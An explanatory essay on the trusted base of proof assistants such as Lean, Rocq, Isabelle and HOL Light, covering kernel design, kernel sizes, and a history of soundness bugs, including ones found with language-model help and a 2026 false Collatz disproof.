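# The trusted base of proof checkers, and what a machine-checked proof certifies

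## What does a proof checker say when it accepts a proof?

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write formal definitions and proofs in a language exact enough for software to check each step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification, the formal statement of what it must do. In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, Wiedijk names Xavier Leroy's C compiler and the programs inside Georges Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem as early successes in software verification. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, holds about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to the 2026 lecture *Introduction to Lean*.

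Wiedijk compares proof assistants with compilers. Both read source code, but a compiler produces a program that runs, while a proof assistant produces only a yes or a no. The significance of a yes depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what people think it means. Much of the trusted base is software and some of it is logic, but part of it is only the judgement of whoever wrote the statement being proved.

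### A small theorem on its way to the kernel

One example is the theorem that m + n = n + m for all natural numbers m and n. Lean's library defines the natural numbers as an inductive type, which is a data type defined by listing the ways to construct its values. `Nat` has two constructors, `zero` and `succ`, where `succ` takes a number to the next one. Only values built with these constructors are natural numbers. Lean derives a reasoning rule from this definition, called the recursor `Nat.rec`. Given an item for zero and a method for getting from the item for any n to the item for n + 1, the rule produces an item for every natural number. This is recursion when the items are values and mathematical induction when they are proofs.

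Addition is a recursion on the second argument: m + 0 is m, and m + succ n is succ (m + n). Both equations hold by plain computation. Their mirror images, 0 + n = n and succ m + n = succ (m + n), do not, because the recursion never looks at the left-hand number. Each needs its own proof by induction, and the library stores the results under the names `Nat.zero_add` and `Nat.succ_add`. With those in hand a user can write:

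```
theorem addition_commutes (m n : Nat) : m + n = n + m := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.succ_add, ih]
```

The first line contains the statement. Everything after `by` is a script of tactics, which are instructions for building the proof. The tactic `induction` splits the proof into two cases. For zero, the goal is m + 0 = 0 + m, and rewriting (`rw`) with the two named equations reduces both sides to m. For the successor of k, the script may use the hypothesis `ih`, which is m + k = k + m. The first two rewrites turn the goal into succ (m + k) = succ (k + m), and rewriting with `ih` makes the two sides identical.

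Lean first parses this text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then turns the tree into full formal terms. It works out that `+` means addition of natural numbers here, not of matrices or real numbers, fills in every type the user left out, and runs the tactics. A tactic is a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a proof file and can build terms or declarations directly. Users often write their own metaprograms, some of them very elaborate.

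What the script leaves behind is a proof term, the complete low-level proof object. Lean will print it on request. For a theorem like this one, as *Introduction to Lean* describes, the printed term contains a variant of the recursor, a chain of steps that the rewrites produced, and the names of the lemmas (their proofs stay where they are). Without the bookkeeping it has this shape:

```
fun m n =>
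  Nat.rec (motive := fun x => m + x = x + m)
    (proof that m + 0 = 0 + m)
    (fun k ih => proof that m + succ k = succ k + m)
    n
```

The elaborator passes the term and the statement to the kernel, the only part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. The kernel does not use the script. If a buggy tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactic. This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program be able to check stored proofs.

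### How a proof can have a type

In ordinary programming, types classify data. The number 3 has type `Nat`, and a function that doubles numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. In Lean's logic, a version of the Calculus of Constructions, a proposition is also a type, and the values of that type are its proofs. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number and returns a proof about that number. So `addition_commutes` is a function that, when applied to 2 and 3, returns a proof that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2.

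In their tutorial, the Lean developers suggest that readers who find this odd treat it as a coding trick. Each false proposition is encoded as an empty type and each true one as a type with a single element, so exhibiting an element shows that the proposition is true. Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a proof carries no information beyond the truth of what it proves.

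Checking a proof has now become type checking, the same sort of job that compilers do when they reject an attempt to add a number to a word. The kernel computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the type that the user declared, which is the statement of the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, singles out this comparison as the step that decides whether a claimed proof of P really is one. For commutativity the relevant rule is the type of the recursor:

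```
Nat.rec : motive 0 → (∀ n, motive n → motive (succ n)) → ∀ t, motive t
```

The "motive" is the property being proved, here the function that sends x to the statement m + x = x + m. The kernel checks that the first part of the term has type `motive 0`, which unfolds to m + 0 = 0 + m, and that the second part turns a proof for k into a proof for succ k. The whole term then has type `motive n`, and substituting n for x gives m + n = n + m. This matches the declared statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the script had built a term without the induction hypothesis, there would have been a type mismatch somewhere in the second part.

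Two expressions match if they compute to the same thing, so the kernel has to compute to check whether they match. For example, one standard tactic proves 2 + 2 = 4 with a term only a couple of nodes long, and the kernel evaluates a test for the equation during checking. A short proof term can therefore take a lot of computation to check, and the code that does the evaluation is part of the trusted base.

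The kernel does not fill in missing details or check that recursive definitions terminate. Without a termination check, it would be unsound if it accepted recursion as users write it. Someone could define a proof p by the equation p := p, which doesn't restrict what p proves, so p would pass as a proof of any statement. The elaborator therefore has to translate recursive definitions into uses of recursors like `Nat.rec`, which always descend towards a base case, and the kernel accepts only the translated form.

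Rocq also checks proof terms. Isabelle and HOL Light use a different design. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a small teaching prover, contrasts the two. In the second design, "theorem" is a protected data type, and only a short list of trusted functions can create values of it. Tactics can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions. Those functions are the kernel, and a mistake in any of them does the same damage as a mistake in Lean's type checker.

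### What the yes means

In the Lean editor the verdict appears as a blue double check mark beside the theorem. By the account in the Lean reference manual, the mark indicates that the elaborator could make sense of the statement, and that the kernel accepted a proof of it that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. (An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, on which later proofs may depend; Lean's standard library has three.) Put generally, acceptance means:

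*This statement is derivable from these axioms in this logic, provided this program ran correctly on this input.*

When a proof checker accepts a proof, a particular version of its kernel has accepted a term as a proof of a formal statement, using certain axioms and a certain logic. The elaborator produces the formal statement, which may not match what the user meant. The axioms include any added by imported files, even indirect imports, and the check mark doesn't show which ones they are. The logic differs between proof assistants. The verdict applies only to the term and statement that were checked together. Because a faulty tactic could substitute an easier goal during the proof, Peano Lab's final check compares the finished proof with the goal the user first entered.

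"Derivable" is also weaker than "true". Derivable statements are true if the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, but running the checker can't establish either condition. Peano Lab likewise treats acceptance by its own small checker as evidence that a formula follows from the encoded rules and axioms, and leaves open whether those axioms are consistent and whether the checker's code is correct.

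A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance. The kernel rejects a particular term, and the statement may still have a valid proof that nobody has written. The checker may also never finish. The Lean developers acknowledge that their type checker can be made to run forever, though as far as they know this has happened only with code crafted for the purpose. Neither a rejection nor a failure to finish is evidence that the statement is false.

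### Why one proof of False is enough

Lean's developers state consistency as the claim that, without axioms, no closed term has type `False`. A closed term is one that rests on no undischarged hypothesis. Ruling out a proof of this one proposition matters for all the others because `False` is defined so that a proof of it would yield a proof of any proposition.

`False` is an inductive type with no constructors. A recursor takes one case per constructor, which means two for `Nat` and none for `False`. So the function `False.elim` can turn a proof of `False` into a proof of any proposition without being given any cases. Normally there is no proof of `False` to apply it to. But if h is a proof of `False`, then `False.elim h` is a well-typed proof of 2 = 5. The Lean manual contains this example, with h supplied by an axiom that declares `False` to hold. Logicians call the rule *ex falso quodlibet*,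 or the principle of explosion. The logics of Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light also include it.

If a faulty checker accepts even one small falsehood that the logic can refute, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement. In Lean, "not p" is defined as the function type p → `False`, so applying a proof of "not p" to a proof of p gives `False`. Suppose a bug lets through a proof of 0 = 1. Lean already has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, because zero and successor are different constructors, and the two proofs together give `False`. Every statement follows from `False`, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. This is why a soundness bug is defined as a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of `False`.

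A soundness bug in the kernel can make every statement provable, but proofs that don't use the bug remain valid. Addition is still commutative, and the proof above probably doesn't use the bug. However, we can no longer infer that a statement is derivable just because the kernel accepted its proof. How much that matters depends on whether the proof's author could have found the bug and had any reason to use it.

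### The layers of the trusted base

Mario Carneiro, whose master's thesis describes Lean's type theory in detail, once itemised on the Lean forum what a Lean user has to trust, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces his list. It runs from the soundness of the logic down to firmware and cosmic rays. Regrouped, and with the axioms and the meaning of the statement added, it gives eight layers:

| Layer | What has to hold | What goes wrong if it fails |
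|---|---|---|
| Logic | The rules, as written on paper, never lead to `False` | A perfect checker accepts a perfect derivation of a falsehood |
| Axioms | Whatever the proof assumes is true, and consistent with the rest | The theorem follows only from something false |
| Kernel | The checking program implements the rules of the logic | The kernel accepts a term that the logic forbids, at worst a proof of `False` |
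| Compiler and hardware under the kernel | Compiler, number library, operating system and processor execute the kernel as its source code directs | Correct source code returns a wrong verdict |
| Path by which the proof reached the kernel | The kernel really checked this term against this statement | The user sees a check mark for a theorem that the kernel never examined |
| Definitions in the statement | Names such as `Nat` and `+` stand for what a reader assumes | The theorem is correct but concerns other objects |
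| Intended meaning | The formal statement expresses the informal claim | A valid proof supports a claim that nobody meant to make |
| Running program (software only) | The compiled program behaves like the verified model, the formal description that the theorem is about | The theorem holds for the model while the machine does something else |

Most of these layers look trivial for commutativity of addition. Anyone can read the definition of `Nat`, and the intended meaning is hardly in dispute. But a theorem about an operating system may depend on thousands of definitions, which can make the lower half of the table harder to inspect than the kernel. The Lean developers therefore distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

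*Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes between trusting a theorem about a Lean program and trusting that the theorem holds for the compiled executable. The theorem's proof is like any other, so trusting it doesn't require trusting Lean's compiler. To apply the theorem to the executable, one must also trust the compiler that translates Lean to C and the C compiler. If a programmer has replaced a Lean function with faster hand-written code, one must also trust that the replacement computes the same thing.

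The elaborator has no row of its own. Nobody needs to trust it for the proof, because the kernel checks what it produces. But the elaborator also processes the statement, and the kernel has no access to what the user typed. If the elaborator interprets a symbol in an unexpected way, the kernel will check a proof of the unexpected statement. Metaprograms add further risks because they run with the same freedom as any other program on the user's computer. Most only build terms. But according to the Lean manual, metaprograms may add declarations that the kernel never checked. A hostile one could also tamper with the machine on which all later checks run.

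## Why is a small checker supposed to be enough?

A proof checker can be small because it does not have to find the proof. The search can take years of human work, heavy automation or luck, and none of it has to be reliable. Once every step is written out, a fairly simple program can confirm that each one follows by a permitted rule. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built this division of labour into Automath, a formal language for mathematics that he began to develop in 1967.

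A recent case shows how unequal the jobs of finding and checking a proof can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had full confidence in the proof. The check did not depend on how reliable Claude is.

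The logician Henk Barendregt named the de Bruijn criterion in 1997. In the passage that pqnelson quotes in *On Kernel Size*, he asks that proof objects be public, that "a reasonably simple proof-checker" be able to verify them, and that a person be able to verify the checker by hand. In 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk instead emphasized that anyone who doubts the original verdict should be able to repeat the check with a small program of their own choosing, even if the proof fills several megabytes. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, writes in a blog post, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), that the main attraction of this version is that somebody who completely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker themselves. They then have to trust only their own program and the logic.

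### Theorems without stored proofs

Stored proofs take up a lot of memory. Robin Milner had this problem in 1972 with the proof assistant Stanford LCF, on a computer that could address little more than 1 MB and that dozens of researchers shared. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he kept the theorems and discarded the steps of their proofs. His colleague Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

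If the steps are gone, something else has to guarantee that a formula marked as a theorem really has a proof. Milner used the type system of the programming language to set up the protected data type of theorems, here called `thm`, on which Isabelle and HOL Light still rely. In HOL Light the functions that can create a `thm` are ten primitive inference rules, which the ITP School (2023) slides set out. Three of them are:

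```
ASSUME : term -> thm           from p, make the theorem p ⊢ p
TRANS  : thm -> thm -> thm     from s = t and t = u, make s = u
EQ_MP  : thm -> thm -> thm     from p = q and p, make q
```

The compiler rejects code that tries to build a `thm` in any other way, so a faulty tactic can't turn a non-theorem into a theorem. The rules mention equality but not "and" or "or", because HOL Light defines those from equality. "True", for example, is the statement that a certain function equals itself, and "p and q" is an equation between two functions that holds exactly when p and q are both true.

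Paulson argues that this LCF architecture enforces the rules as strictly as storing proof objects would, without using the memory they need. He uses the 32 GB in his own machine to run six proof-search engines alongside Isabelle. He admits that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because the system doesn't produce a certificate for anyone else to check. The sceptic also has to trust the host language, since a hole in its type system could let a program forge a theorem.

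People often don't distinguish the two designs. In his project proposal, Wiedijk counts HOL Light among the systems that satisfy the de Bruijn criterion because its kernel is small. Paulson insists that the LCF architecture is an alternative to the criterion. His usage fits the 2005 wording better, since an LCF system discards its proofs and an independent program then can't check them. An LCF system can meet the criterion if someone adds a tool that records and exports the proof steps.

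### A checker for hostile code

Andrew Appel and his colleagues tried to find out how small a useful checker could be. Their application was proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted supplier sends a machine-language program with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so an attacker who finds a bug in the checker can get dangerous code accepted. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues describe a checker for programs on the Sparc processor. It checks a proof that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range.

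Their whole trusted base came to 2,668 lines. Java virtual machines, which also run code from strangers, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. An earlier system had used proof-carrying code to reduce the trusted base to 36,000 lines.

Only 803 of the 2,668 lines were C code. The parser took 428 of them, and the actual proof checking, which consists of type checking and comparing terms, took 167. The program used no library functions and made only two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit. The other 1,865 lines contained the axioms and the definitions that specify what "safe" means. Most of those lines described the Sparc, with 460 on how to decode its instructions and 1,005 on what each instruction does.

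To keep the total low, the team rewrote their definitions by hand to state every argument explicitly, which added 124 lines. The tool in which they wrote their proofs lets users leave out arguments that it can infer, but trusting that inference would have added about 5,000 lines of code. Letting the tool fill in the arguments and then reading its output would have expanded 1,700 lines of definitions to 11,000.

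Although the team was trying to build the smallest possible checker, they enlarged it to handle arithmetic. Machine code is full of 32-bit numbers, so proofs about it constantly need facts such as 456 + 25 = 481. The team added 55 lines that let the checker do such sums directly. Otherwise they would have needed millions of lines of axioms.

### How small is small?

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison, who wrote the system, puts its kernel at around 400 lines of OCaml. Myreen's lecture *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (2019) gives about 2,000 lines for the kernel of Milawa, a prover written in Lisp. Wiedijk compared the larger systems in the late 2000s, and his figures are still the best available for several of them.

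| Checker | Approximate size in lines | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 400 | *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* |
| HOL Light | 700 | Wiedijk |
| Sparc safety checker | 803, plus 1,865 of axioms and definitions | Appel and colleagues |
| Milawa | 2,000 | Myreen |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | Wiedijk |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | Wiedijk |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | Wiedijk |
| Coq (now Rocq) | 14,000 | Wiedijk |

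Metamath proofs consist almost entirely of substitutions, so people have written working verifiers in a few hundred lines. The Metamath community runs several verifiers, by different authors, on every proposed change to its main library. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, is under 5,000 lines long. This gives a rough idea of how much code Lean's logic requires.

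Multiplying these sizes by a bug rate gives a rough estimate of how many bugs to expect. Wiedijk cites about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and 0.1 for programs on space missions. At the first rate, a kernel of 700 lines would have between one and two bugs, and a kernel of 14,000 lines would have 28. *On Kernel Size* assumes 20 bugs per thousand lines and arrives at 441 lines as the upper limit for a program that might be free of bugs. That limit is very generous, because at the assumed rate 441 lines would contain almost nine bugs on average, with about a one in 7,000 chance of containing none.

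I wouldn't put much weight on any of these numbers, because the rates come from ordinary software, which gets less scrutiny per line than a proof kernel, and many kernel bugs only cause a crash or the rejection of a valid proof. A small kernel makes other safeguards practical. One person can read 400 lines in an afternoon, a determined volunteer can write a second checker from scratch, and researchers can hope to prove the code correct. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers list the C++ reference kernel and three others, two in Rust and one in Lean, and point out that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs.

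### What Lean's kernel has to do

In his early design notes for Lean, de Moura also wrote that the kernel "should be minimal" and that other people should find it easy to write their own type checkers, according to his slides on the project's history. Lean 0.1 did not have inductive types, but the current kernel does, along with several other features that HOL Light's kernel lacks.

Nested inductive types are the most intricate. Here is a definition of trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

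```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The definition is nested because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, read the source code and described how the kernel handles such a definition in the forum thread *nested inductives in the kernel* (2024). The kernel makes a copy of `List` that can hold only trees. It checks `Tree` and the copy together, as two types that refer to each other, and derives their recursors. Then it replaces the copy with `List Tree` in the results, so users never see the copy. An error at any of these stages could make the kernel unsound.

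Building a number like four billion from `zero` and `succ` is impractical, so Lean's kernel represents large numbers the way other software does and calculates with them directly. The checker from Appel's team does much the same in 55 lines, but only for 32-bit numbers. Lean's code is more complicated because its natural numbers have no upper limit.

The kernel also has to track universe levels. In Lean every type has a type, and a type of all types, itself included, would lead to a contradiction. Lean avoids this by arranging types in an endless series of levels. Definitions can leave the level open, so the kernel has to compare expressions such as "the larger of u and v + 1" without being given values for u and v.

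Finally, Lean's kernel does computation when it compares two expressions. HOL Light's kernel has only one very weak rule of this kind, by which applying the function x ↦ t to x gives t. Code outside the kernel has to build every longer calculation from the primitive rules.

These additions seem to have made soundness bugs more likely. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and a built-in way to extract the fields of a structure, all to improve performance, and these changes introduced some soundness bugs. Lean 4 also has many more users, which may explain some of the difference.

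### What belongs in a kernel?

In July 2026, a bug in the handling of nested inductive types let Ramana Kumar get Lean's kernel to accept a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture. Paulson responded with *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But systems that store proof objects tend to put inductive types and recursion into the kernel, and he doubts that they need to.

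In Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, by contrast, when a user defines a type of trees, code outside the kernel constructs it from existing types and proves the induction rule as an ordinary theorem. Programming all those proofs is laborious for the developers, but if they make a mistake, the kernel rejects a step and the definition fails. In Lean, the same mistake could produce a proof of `False`.

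The usual reply is that large proofs would otherwise take too long to check. In a 2023 discussion with Breitner, Mario Carneiro, who wrote the Lean checker in Lean, named correctness and performance as the two main requirements for a kernel. He added that it is hard to tell which optimisations are critical. Storing proofs increases the need for optimisation. An LCF system can carry out a million small steps without storing them, while a system with proof objects has to write them all into the proof unless the kernel can replace them with a calculation.

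Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, provides some evidence against this reply. The project had to verify a large number of linear inequalities, and a contributor who posts as practal built a special rewriting engine for the job. His argument that the engine was correct was never machine-checked. In a forum exchange with zozbot234, practal says that Alexey Solovyev later redid this part using only HOL Light's kernel, which he takes as proof that a simple kernel can be fast. But this is a single case, and HOL Light doesn't store its proofs, so the result may not carry over to Lean.

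The performance argument is hard to dispute for arithmetic, given what Appel's team found, but it is weaker for nested inductive types. Lean's own developers had doubts about these types two years before the Collatz episode. In the 2024 thread *kernel extension*, Breitner proposed moving most of the code for them out of the kernel. Arthur Adjedj, who was working on an extension of that code, believed that Lean 3 had translated such types outside the kernel, and that the developers had probably dropped this for performance. Carneiro said he would love to see nested inductive types removed. He also recalled that the Lean 3 translation was "both buggy and incomplete", though bugs outside the kernel inconvenience users without making false statements provable.

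Removing the feature is harder than leaving it out would have been. Breitner planned to let the kernel accept the private copy of `List` as a separate type and swap in the real one afterwards. Carneiro objected that such new equations change how the whole system computes, and that the wrong ones could make it run forever. The feature stayed. Adjedj also noticed that the kernel never type-checked the recursors it generated, so a programming error there could go undetected. Breitner said that if he had to bet on where someone would find a soundness bug, the code for mutually defined types would be high on his list.

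### A proof of what?

Randy Pollack's essay *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) explains why even a 400-line kernel with no bugs would leave work to do. Someone who is offered a formal proof has to ask whether it is a derivation in the stated logic, and whether the formula it derives means what people say it means. A machine can answer the first question, but the second is informal, so somebody has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

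Appel and colleagues ask "is the proved theorem meaningful?" and answer that every definition the theorem uses, directly or indirectly, belongs to the trusted base. The supplier of the code may choose the proof but must not choose the axioms or the statement, or they could substitute a theorem that is true but irrelevant. Those axioms and definitions make up 70 per cent of the Sparc checker's 2,668 lines, and a shorter type checker would not make them easier to read.

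Checking that the Riemann hypothesis has been stated correctly is fairly easy, because Lean users can state it in a few lines once they have defined the zeta function. Even so, the Lean organisation and the Mathlib Initiative checked whether the code stated the right hypothesis as well as whether the proof was valid, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Paulson thinks the danger of a wrong statement is greater when it describes something in the real world. He singles out computer security, where he has often seen people formalise a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

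His own remedy is to write proofs that people can read. LCF kernels and independent checkers don't process the script a person wrote, but a reader who follows a legible script may notice that the steps don't go as expected and trace the problem to a wrong definition. Alpöge's proof is not legible. He described its 17 million lines as "full of garbage", and mathematicians still have no readable account of the argument.

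## What soundness bugs have proof checkers had?

Proof checkers have accepted proofs of `False` many times, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week. Sometimes the logic itself is inconsistent, which makes even a perfect checker for it worthless. Sometimes the logic is fine but its rule for adding definitions is too permissive. Most often, the rules are correct but the program doesn't implement them correctly.

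### From paradoxes to programming errors

In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, including itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed a year later that such a theory is inconsistent. His argument adapts an old paradox about orderings. An ordering is well-founded if it has no endless descent. With a type of all types, one can form the collection of all well-founded orderings and rank them by size, putting A below B if A fits inside B underneath some element of B. This collection is also well-founded, so it is one of its own members and lies below itself. One can then step down from it to itself forever, which contradicts its well-foundedness.

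Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory allows every step of Girard's derivation of a contradiction, so even a bug-free checker for that theory would accept it. Martin-Löf had to change the theory, and Lean and Rocq use universe levels to prevent the paradox.

A subtler bug let Isabelle accept some circular definitions. Its users can declare a constant first and define it later, type by type, which lets one plus sign serve for both numbers and matrices. They could also try to define a constant in terms of itself, such as by declaring a truth value c and then defining it as "not c". Isabelle rejected circles like this, but its check followed only references from one constant to another. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu noticed that a circle can also pass through a type. For example, a user could declare a truth value c, define a type T whose elements are "true" and c, and then define c as the claim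 that T has two different elements. If c is true, T contains only "true", so c is false. If c is false, T has two different elements, so c is true.

Isabelle/HOL's rule about which definitions to admit was wrong, although the underlying logic was consistent and the program did what its developers intended. Isabelle2016 has a stricter check that also follows references through types.

An early version of Lean 4 could prove 1 = 0 because of a simple programming error. Lean's library defines the remainder of n divided by 0 to be n. To save time, the kernel called a C routine instead of unfolding this definition, and the routine returned 0. The library therefore had a proof that 1 mod 0 is 1, while the kernel calculated that it is 0. In a forum discussion in January 2021, Mario Carneiro found the same mistake in the routine for large numbers, and Markus Himmel reported that Lean's strictest checking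 level made no difference.

An error like this is the easiest to repair. The developers patch the program, users recheck their old proofs, and every proof that didn't depend on the bug still passes. Other errors may require a stricter rule for definitions, which can break work that never relied on the error, or a new logic, which can break nearly everything.

A programming error can also bring back an old paradox. Versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 of Rocq wrongly simplified one expression for a universe level, so that a type two levels above the base counted as only one level above it. The known exploit uses Antonius Hurkens's compact version of Girard's paradox.

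### Two decades of bugs in Rocq

Rocq's developers keep a public file of critical bugs. The edition released with version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, goes back to version 8.0. It lists 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one that was probably not exploitable. Most entries give the versions affected, who found the bug, and an estimate of how likely a user is to trigger it by accident.

Some of the 56 entries don't concern the kernel. Two of the unfixed bugs can cause `Print Assumptions`, the command that lists what a theorem depends on, to omit that a safety check was switched off. Six of the fixed bugs are conflicts with axioms in the standard library. In one of these, a library about sets had been inconsistent without its authors' knowledge since its introduction in version 6.1.

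The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, is in the code that evaluates expressions to compare them. Rocq has a plain evaluator, a faster one that runs bytecode on a virtual machine, and one that compiles terms to native code through the programming language OCaml. From version 8.1, the virtual machine could confuse two constructors of the same type if the type had more than 256 of them. Confusing two constructors, such as zero and successor, is enough to prove `False`. The native compiler in version 8.5 gave the Greek letter α and the name `__U03b1_` the same OCaml name, and two of the developers used this to identify `True` with `False`.

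Any compiler might have bugs like these, but they matter more here because the compiler is part of the trusted base. The slower evaluator can have bugs too, but 16 of the 19 bugs did not affect coqchk, the separate checker that comes with Rocq, mostly because coqchk doesn't use the virtual machine or the native compiler.

Some of the bugs lasted only one release. Version 8.13.0 introduced a buffer overflow in floating-point arithmetic, and 8.13.1 fixed it. But a change on 23 May 2006, which let a single definition of a type like `List` serve at several universe levels, caused four separate bugs that took years to find and fix. The developers fixed one in 2011, one in 2014 and two in 2019. By the last fix, more than 13 years after the change, thousands of people had used the system.

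No entry in the file names a theorem that turned out to be false. This is only weak evidence that no real development depended on one of these bugs, because the file has no field for recording such a theorem. The developers' risk estimates are further evidence. They judge many of the bugs unlikely to occur by chance, or say that an exploit needs a plugin or file crafted by hand.

There are exceptions. While running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library, Enrico Tassi discovered that Rocq was losing universe constraints between files. The bug's entry warns that people could exploit it by mistake. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, multiplying large integers gave wrong results on 32-bit machines. The developers rated that bug critical because it affected every calculation with one of the standard number libraries on those machines.

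A more recent bug was in Rocq's termination test. Lean's kernel accepts only recursors, but Rocq's kernel accepts recursive definitions roughly as users write them and tests whether they terminate. When several functions call one another, the test must identify which of their arguments stay the same throughout. According to VulnCheck's security advisory *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint*, the test checked only calls from a function to itself. If there were none, it treated all the arguments as unchanged, even if one of them grew whenever one function called another. Users could therefore define a number equal to its own successor, and so prove `False` without any axioms, plugins or unsafe settings. The bug first appeared in Coq 8.20, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it.

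### Looking for bugs with a language model

People used to find soundness bugs mostly by reading the source code or by following up odd behaviour. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, search for them. It produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in the independent Lean checker nanoda, and one in Carneiro's checker lean4lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

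Stérin cautioned that the expert hints for Rocq had been more precise than the others. Better hints help a search find more bugs, whatever the quality of the code, so these results are not a reliable ranking of the checkers.

Lean's official kernel had at least one soundness bug at the time that the model, or the way Stérin used it, missed. The bug was in the code for nested inductive types and came to light four months later.

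### An assumption that outlived its proof

To check a proof of "p implies q", a kernel assumes p and checks that q follows. Lean's kernel represents the assumption with a temporary variable. The assumption holds only within the proof of q, so the variable must not appear in the finished result.

Lean's kernel checked definitions and theorems for leftover variables, but it did not check opaque declarations, which are definitions that the kernel type-checks once and never unfolds. NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, identifies the missing call to this check. A metaprogram could get the kernel to create a temporary variable of type `False` and then declare an opaque constant with that variable as its body. The kernel would accept the constant as a proof of `False`.

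Patrick Hulin found this bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it became Lean issue #14484. The developers released the fix in version 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that they didn't consider the bug very dangerous because the metaprogram has to run in the same process as the kernel, where hostile code can already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways. The bug didn't affect people who check suspicious proofs with Comparator, a tool that exports a finished proof and has it checked in a separate process.

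OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10. As of 21 November 2026, exploit code was public but no real attack had been reported. OffSeq says version 4.32.2 fixed the bug, but this disagrees with Lean's release notes and is probably one version too late.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, three days after the release of Lean 4.32.1, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps and used no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

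On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue #14576. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and contained no insight about Collatz sequences. The same bug could have been used to prove the conjecture just as easily.

The bug was in the treatment of nested inductive types, where the kernel temporarily replaces a container such as `List` with a private copy. Lists have one parameter, the type of their elements. But a container can also have a parameter that none of its constructors' fields mention:

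```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (tag : Nat) where
  | wrap : α → Tagged α tag

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 7 → Tree
```

The parameter `tag` is called a phantom parameter. A value of type `Tagged Tree 7` contains a tree, and the 7 is only a label on the type. When the kernel makes its private copy of `Tagged`, the copy has one field, for the tree, and omits the 7. The kernel checks the copy, finds no error, and puts `Tagged Tree 7` back into the definition without ever having checked that 7 is a natural number.

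A metaprogram could replace the argument 7 with a meaningless term, and the kernel would accept a type whose definition contained that term. This was enough to derive `False`. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too.

Anyone who wrote the bad definition in the usual way would have got an error, because the elaborator does check phantom arguments. Kumar's proof avoided the elaborator by using a metaprogram to pass the definition straight to the kernel. So ordinary users had been relying on the elaborator for protection, although Lean's design doesn't require anyone to trust it.

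### Why nanoda accepted it too

nanoda did check the phantom argument, but it had another bug. A projection is an operation that takes a field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate out of a pair. It includes the name of the structure that it expects, and older versions of nanoda didn't compare this name with the type of the value. The meaningless term in Kumar's proof was a projection for one structure, applied to a value of an unrelated one. Lean's kernel never looked at the term, and nanoda looked at it but saw no problem.

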